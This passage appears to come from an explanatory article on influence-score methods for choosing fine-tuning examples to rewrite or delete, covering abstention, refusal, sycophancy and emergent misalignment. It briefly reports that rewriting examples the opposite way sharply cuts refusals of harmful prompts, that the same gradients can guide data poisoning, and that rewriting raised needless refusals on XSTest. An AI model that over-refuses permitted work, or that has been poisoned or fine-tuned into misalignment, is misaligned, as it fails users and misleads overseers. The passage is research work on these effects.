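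Luo and colleagues measured a related change by scoring the original and rewritten answers on the same trained model. The scores of the harmful examples reversed sign after aligned rewriting and changed more than the scores of the helpful examples. Many helpful examples already contained an abstention, so there was less to change in them.

Both the choice of examples and their new answers mattered. On OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by influence score gave larger and longer-lasting effects than choosing them by TRAK, gradient similarity, loss or a probe for unanswerable questions. Examples chosen with OLMo2-1B also worked much better than random ones on the other three models, so a developer might be able to compute the scores on a small model.

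The method starts with 300 questions paired with suitable abstentions, and a simpler alternative would be to write more such pairs and add them to the training data. These comparisons don't include that alternative, so they don't show whether rewriting 1,600 existing examples is better than adding 1,600 new ones. The results do show that influence scores can be used to find prompts where a different answer would change the behaviour, although the scores mostly failed to predict the effect of deletion.

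Rewriting had side effects too. When the harmful examples were rewritten as abstentions, precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, fell from 75 to 64 percent for Qwen3.5-2B. The side effect was larger when Luo and colleagues applied the method to refusing dangerous requests. On OLMo2-7B, rewriting the helpful examples as refusals raised the score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, while deleting them left it at 0.78. But rewriting also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, from 0.52 to 0.25.

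Rewriting the same examples in the opposite direction lowered the score on the harmful prompts to 0.33. The same gradients can guide data poisoning. Koh and Liang flipped a classifier's prediction on 335 of 591 test images by making an invisible change to one training image for each test image.

### Why a correct ranking can give a weak intervention

**Deleting the top-ranked examples changes little if the remaining ones supply the same information**, as with the false sentence on a hundred pages. In a similar case, Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5 percent of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. Deleting the most influential 20 percent therefore left far more than enough bad advice to misalign the model.

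The shared information may not be obvious from the text. Similarly, the influential sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues found did not always contain the property in question. In Rosser and Lee's data, only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Yet deleting the 10 percent of examples that scored highest for saying "your feelings are valid" did not make the model say it any less often. Models trained only on coding problems also showed most of the seven behaviours to some degree.

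**The model may already have the behaviour before fine-tuning.** Rosser and Lee suspect that their fine-tuning largely made the model act as an assistant more consistently, and that habits from earlier training came with this role. With the model from before fine-tuning, they tried starting answers with "Okay", and also counting only the answers that were usable as an assistant's. These adjustments closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model for some behaviours, but starting with "Okay" did not increase refusals at all. No choice of fine-tuning examples can remove a habit that comes from earlier data, as long as the remaining examples still teach the model to act as an assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of OLMo 3, from before a training stage that included instructions and worked reasoning.

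Adding the selected examples to a different training set can help tell these cases apart. Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusals, but adding the 25 percent of examples that scored highest for refusal did. Together with the drop in refusals after deletion, this is good evidence that those examples taught the behaviour. A small selection of the bad career advice was also enough to cause misalignment, but deleting a larger selection barely reduced it, because the remaining examples could teach the same thing.
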